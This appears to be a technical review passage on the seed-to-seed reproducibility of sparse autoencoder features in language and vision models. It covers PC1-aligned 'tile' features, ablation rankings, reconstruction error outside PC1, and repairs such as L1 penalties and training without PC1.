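On this view, a high importance score doesn't make a feature less arbitrary. Ablating the feature changes the model's output, but the autoencoder's training seed determined which vector we subtracted.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic, reporting a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on language-model activations. But they measure consistency as the average cosine between matched features, so we can't compare it with a 30% sharing rate. For example, the average would be 0.80 if 60% of features matched perfectly and the rest had a cosine of 0.5.

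They also adapt a theorem about when a dictionary is unique. Suppose two dictionaries both reconstruct the data perfectly with at most k features per token, and neither can produce the same vector from two different sets of k activations. If the data cover enough combinations of features, the dictionaries must be the same except for the order and scale of their features. Real autoencoders leave reconstruction errors, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that their features will recur after retraining.

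Some of the disagreement between seeds may come from too little training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared BatchTopK autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of features had a close match after training on 5 million tokens, but 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction often came close to the 500-million-token level much sooner. But in GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 8% of features almost never reappeared under other seeds, even after training on 10 billion tokens.

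### The least reproducible features can rank highest

A low overall sharing rate matters more if the most important features are less likely to recur, as Delisle and Tan found in seven of ten language models. They trained TopK autoencoders with 64 active features per token on a middle layer of each model, usually with five seeds. They ranked features by how much setting each one to zero raised the model's loss. The baseline was the model running on the full reconstruction, without the reconstruction error added back. They counted a feature as shared if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with any decoder direction in the other dictionary.

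In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no match in another run. For 50 randomly chosen features, the expected number is about 27.

Delisle and Tan trace this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. Early layers write these values, and later attention layers attend heavily to the tokens that carry them. The values are so large that most of the variance in the activation vectors can lie along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). In the middle layers of these models, PC1 accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

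The table gives the percentage of top-50 features that recur in another run, for four ways of scoring importance.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | Sharing, whole dictionary | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Attribution | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97.0 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 12.5 | 7.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4 | 62.9 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 47.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
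| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9 | 66.2 | 39.5 | 39.5 | 17.0 | 11.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1 | 58.1 | 87.0 | 86.5 | 45.5 | 34.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0 | 58.1 | 92.0 | 95.0 | 16.0 | 31.0 |

The two Gemma models, where PC1 is least dominant, don't show the problem under ablation. But their top features by attribution or integrated gradients recur less often than the average feature. (Some of the integrated-gradient runs for Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B did not fully converge.)

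In GPT-2, 60% of the top 300 features recur after retraining, a higher share than in the dictionary as a whole. The 40% that don't recur are a problem because researchers usually look at the top features first. Across all features, ablation effect and reproducibility have a weak positive rank correlation, between 0.11 and 0.19 in every model.

The autoencoders in this study were small, with four times as many features as the activation vector has entries, and they were trained on little data, reusing 5 million tokens about 16 times each. Doubling the dictionary size for GPT-2 didn't reduce the number of features involved in the problem, but larger autoencoders trained on much more text might behave differently.

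### How each seed rebuilds PC1

PC1 itself doesn't depend on the seed, but each dictionary can reconstruct it from different features. Let v be the unit vector along PC1 and u a unit vector perpendicular to it. Suppose an activation vector has a component of size a along v. One feature with the direction v can reconstruct this component with an activation of a. Two features can also do it, with the directions

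cos θ v + sin θ u and cos θ v − sin θ u

and an activation of a / (2 cos θ) each. Their parts along u cancel, so the reconstruction is exact. TopK limits only the number of active features, so it doesn't favour the single feature as long as there is room for both.

Another seed may use a different direction, u′, perpendicular to both PC1 and u. Every feature in the first pair then has a cosine of cos²θ with every feature in the second. At θ = 60°, this is 0.25, far below the threshold of 0.7. The two dictionaries reconstruct PC1 equally well but have no matching features for it.

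Energy rankings can have the same problem. At 60°, each of the two features has an activation of a, so each has as much energy as a single feature that reconstructs the whole component.

Delisle and Tan call these partially aligned features tiles. They measure alignment as the squared cosine between a feature's decoder direction and PC1. Features with an alignment below 0.01 recur about as often as the average feature, but tiles almost never recur (0% to 2.6%). A few dictionaries have a feature with an alignment of at least 0.6, and that feature recurs in every run. Each model has 38 to 106 tiles. Tiles make up about 1% of the features that fire, but their share of the total ablation effect is 2 to 66 times as large as their share of the dictionary.

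Tiles have such large ablation effects because removing one leaves behind a component that it used to cancel, as in the cancelling pair discussed earlier. To test this, Delisle and Tan split the contribution of each top-50 feature into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it. In GPT-2, removing only the perpendicular parts reproduced 97.5% of the total effect, while removing only the parts along PC1 reproduced about 1%. Removing the perpendicular parts reproduced less of the effect in some other models, including Pythia-6.9B (78%) and Llama-3.1-8B (71%).

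Removing features together confirms that their individual effects are misleading. In GPT-2, the loss increases from ablating each of the top 50 features separately add up to 4.83. But when Delisle and Tan removed 455 features with unusually high PC1 alignment all at once, the loss rose by only 2.39.

### Replacement values and the first token

A ranking's reproducibility can also depend on what replaces a feature's activation. In GPT-2, drawing a random replacement from all of the feature's activations, including zeros, gave a top-50 sharing rate of 4%. When Delisle and Tan left the zeros alone and replaced each positive activation with another positive one, the rate was 83%. The rate was probably higher because a tile has similar activations whenever it fires, so the replacement preserves most of the cancellation. The second method gave lower rates in Qwen-2.5-7B (52%) and Pythia-1.4B (27.5%).

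Most of the problem in GPT-2 comes from the first token of each text. Leaving that position out of the loss raised the sharing rate from 5.5% to 70% without any change to the dictionaries. The same fix should also work for Llama-3.1-8B, where excluding first tokens lowers PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, however, PC1 still accounts for 99.7% of the variance with first tokens excluded.

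### Variance explained can hide large errors

PC1 also makes reconstructions look better than they are. If w is its share of the variance, the fraction of variance unexplained splits into two parts:

FVU = w × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − w) × (FVU outside PC1)

The autoencoders reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero, and

FVU outside PC1 ≈ FVU / (1 − w)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, FVU is 0.00037 and w is 0.99888, so FVU / (1 − w) = 0.00037 / 0.00112 = 0.33. The autoencoder mentioned earlier can therefore explain 99.96% of the total variance and still miss a third of the variance not included in w.

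Most of the public dictionaries that Delisle and Tan checked have a much smaller gap. The FVU outside PC1 is 1.02 to 1.05 times the total FVU for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders, and about 2.1 times for Gemma Scope 2. The ratio is about 99 for Qwen Scope, whose developers removed extremely long activation vectors before training. Excluding such vectors from the evaluation lowers the ratio to about 1.03.

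### Making the ranking reproducible

An L1 penalty discourages tiles because they need more total activation. A feature aligned with PC1 needs an activation of a, while the pair needs a / cos θ in total, or 2a at 60°. When Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to TopK training on GPT-2, the top-50 sharing rate rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 fell only from 64.00 to 63.47 and the FVU outside PC1 stayed at about 0.139.

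Surprisingly, the penalty increased the number of partially aligned features from about 65 to 1,307. They still made up 73% of the top 50, but different seeds now mostly learned the same ones. Agreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence that the model uses these features, since a penalty can also lead every seed to the same arbitrary solution. The penalty's strength also needs to be set carefully. In a GPT-2 experiment with slightly different training settings, the same penalty left only 53 features active, and they reconstructed essentially nothing outside PC1.

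ReLU autoencoders, which already have an L1 penalty, had top-50 sharing rates of 95% to 100% in all eight models tested. This reproducibility can come with less accurate reconstruction. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2, a ReLU autoencoder with an L0 of 62 explained 83% of the variance, while a TopK autoencoder with 64 active features explained 89%.

Sharing rates for gated autoencoders ranged from 11% in GPT-2 to 99% in Llama-3.1-8B. These autoencoders don't penalize activation strength, which avoids shrinkage but does little to discourage large activations that cancel each other out. When Delisle and Tan also penalized the parameters that set only activation strength, the rate in GPT-2 rose to 89%.

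Two other repairs deal with PC1 directly. One removes the PC1 component from the activation vectors, trains the autoencoder on the rest, and adds the component back to the reconstruction. The other keeps the existing autoencoder and drops from the ranking every feature with an alignment of at least 0.01, which is only 0.7% to 3.9% of the features that fire. The table gives the top-50 sharing rates, in percent, under zero ablation.

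| Model | Original ranking | PC1-aligned features excluded | Trained without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0 | 95.0 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 |

Training without PC1 also reduced the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) outside PC1, by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. Ordinary autoencoders waste capacity on tokens with massive activations, where about 63 of the 64 active features are at least slightly aligned with PC1. The comparison slightly favours the new method, which stores the PC1 component as an extra number. When the new method was given one fewer feature to compensate, it kept 99% of the improvement in Qwen-2.5-7B and 68% to 80% in three other models.

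Neither repair makes the dictionary as a whole much more reproducible, and the overall sharing rate stays between 44% and 68%. Both repairs also remove the PC1 component from the ranking, although the model depends on it. Replacing PC1 with its average raises the loss from 3.93 to 4.73 in GPT-2 and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B. PC1 should therefore be scored separately, as a single component.

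### A steering test

A reproducible ranking isn't necessarily more useful, so Delisle and Tan also tested whether the top features could change a model's choice between "is" and "are". From each ranking's top 50, they selected up to five features that worked well on separate examples. They copied those features' activations from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject, or the reverse. They counted an edit as successful if it switched the model's preferred verb and copying the same features' activations from a sentence in which only another noun had changed did not.

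| Model | Original ranking | PC1-aligned features excluded | Trained without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

In the first three models, none of the original top 50 features were useful for this task. With PC1-aligned features excluded, using one feature instead of five gave success rates of 8.7% in GPT-2 and 31.8% in Pythia-1.4B, so almost all the improvement came from a single feature. In Pythia-160M, no ranking produced any successful edits.

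Delisle and Tan then replaced the selected features with their closest matches among another seed's top 50. The success rates barely changed, at 8.6% in GPT-2 and 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B. These matches rank near the top and have the same effect as the original features, although only for one task. A sharing rate shows only that a feature has a counterpart somewhere in the other dictionary.

### Stable features and stable subspaces

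Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and estimated the probability that each feature reappears under another seed. About 52% of features were stable, meaning this probability was at least 95%, and 10% were unstable, meaning it was at most 5%.

Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of stable and unstable features. Removing the stable ones damaged the reconstruction and raised GPT-2's next-token loss much more. This is consistent with the inversion Delisle and Tan found, which affects only the very top of the ranking. A typical unstable feature can matter little even if a few dozen have very large ablation effects.

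The strongest evidence against the sceptical view is a control experiment in which autoencoders were trained in the same way on a GPT-2 with random weights. A much smaller share of features was stable than in the trained model, though automated explanations of the features could still score well. Stable features in the trained model therefore depend on something the model learned, not just on the autoencoder's architecture and training procedure.

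Unstable features also have some structure. Together, their directions occupy fewer dimensions than those of stable features, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main dimensions of the unstable features from one seed fit the unstable features from other seeds well. In an artificial example with 32 dimensions, they placed 80 features in general directions and 20 in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly under every seed, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. As with the rotated autoencoder discussed earlier, many sets of directions can describe the same plane.

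This suggests scoring the whole subspace instead of its individual features, because its combined contribution could be reproducible even if each seed divides it up differently. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this mechanism may not explain every unstable feature in a real model. It is also less clear whether the PC1-aligned features of different seeds occupy the same subspace. On a scale where 1 means identical, Delisle and Tan measured an overlap of 0.36 in Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 0.04 expected by chance. In GPT-2, the overlap was 0.68, only slightly above the chance level of 0.59.

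### Predicting stability from one run

Training several autoencoders takes a lot of compute, so it would help to identify stable features from a single one. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* tests six statistics for this on Pythia-70M, using TopK autoencoders with 64 active features per token. The table gives the AUROC of the four best-known statistics, averaged over three seeds. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature scores higher than a randomly chosen unstable one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

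| Statistic | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding | 0.816 |
| Reconstruction contribution per firing | 0.802 |
| Mean activation when firing | 0.780 |
| Firing frequency | 0.610 |
| All six statistics together | 0.869 |

Neighbour crowding is the average cosine between a feature's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. The researchers found that crowded features were more stable. They had expected them to be less stable, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in where to place each direction.

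Two checks suggest that crowded features don't match more closely just because they have many similar directions nearby. First, the researchers randomly rotated the other dictionary, which kept its crowding but destroyed any real correspondence. Crowding then no longer predicted which features had the closest matches. Second, matched features fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 between their activations, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-closest match.

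The strength and reconstruction scores therefore help predict which features will reappear, while frequency helps much less. In GPT-2, frequency predicted this no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.494. Paulo and Belrose also found that many unmatched features fire more often than features shared by all nine of their seeds, although the most frequent features tended to be shared.

A high AUROC doesn't rule out the problem with PC1. The Pythia-70M dictionaries have 8,192 features, so 50 unstable ones at the top of a ranking would barely change the AUROC. The test also leaves out features that match in some seeds but not others, which are probably the hardest to classify.

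### Whether a match has the same effect

Two features can have similar decoder directions but fire on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore tests whether ablating a feature and ablating its match change a model's output in the same way. The experiments use DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that process images. If δ is the change in output from the first ablation and δ′ the change from the second, the error is

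(sum of ‖δ′ − δ‖²) / (sum of ‖δ‖²)

where both sums run over a set of images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25.

Of the matched pairs, 12% passed at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary. When Li shuffled the matches, no pair passed, so the passing pairs reflect a real correspondence between dictionaries. Pairs could still fail when their encoder and decoder cosines were both above 0.7, as 208 of 512 such pairs did at layer 6 of DINOv2.

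We can see why by calculating the same error at the layer where the features are, before the rest of the model runs. For decoder directions of length one, it is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activations across all inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall activation strengths. Even if the activations are identical, so that r and ρ are both 1, a decoder cosine of 0.7 gives an error of 0.6. To get the error down to 0.25, the cosine has to be at least 0.875. A sharing rate based on a cosine of 0.7 can therefore overstate how many ablation results would carry over to another dictionary.

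This error is a good substitute for the full test. It wrongly predicted the outcome for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, and it doesn't require running the later layers. Combining several features from the second dictionary, in case it had split the original feature, made few of the failed pairs pass. For example, the number of passing pairs in the smaller DINOv2 dictionary rose only from 1,790 to 1,852.

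Features that passed in all four other seeds usually reconstructed more variance than random sets of the same size. In DINOv2 layer 6, they reconstructed more than every one of the 200 random sets drawn for each of the five autoencoders. In the smaller layer-11 dictionary, they reconstructed more than every random set for only one of the five.
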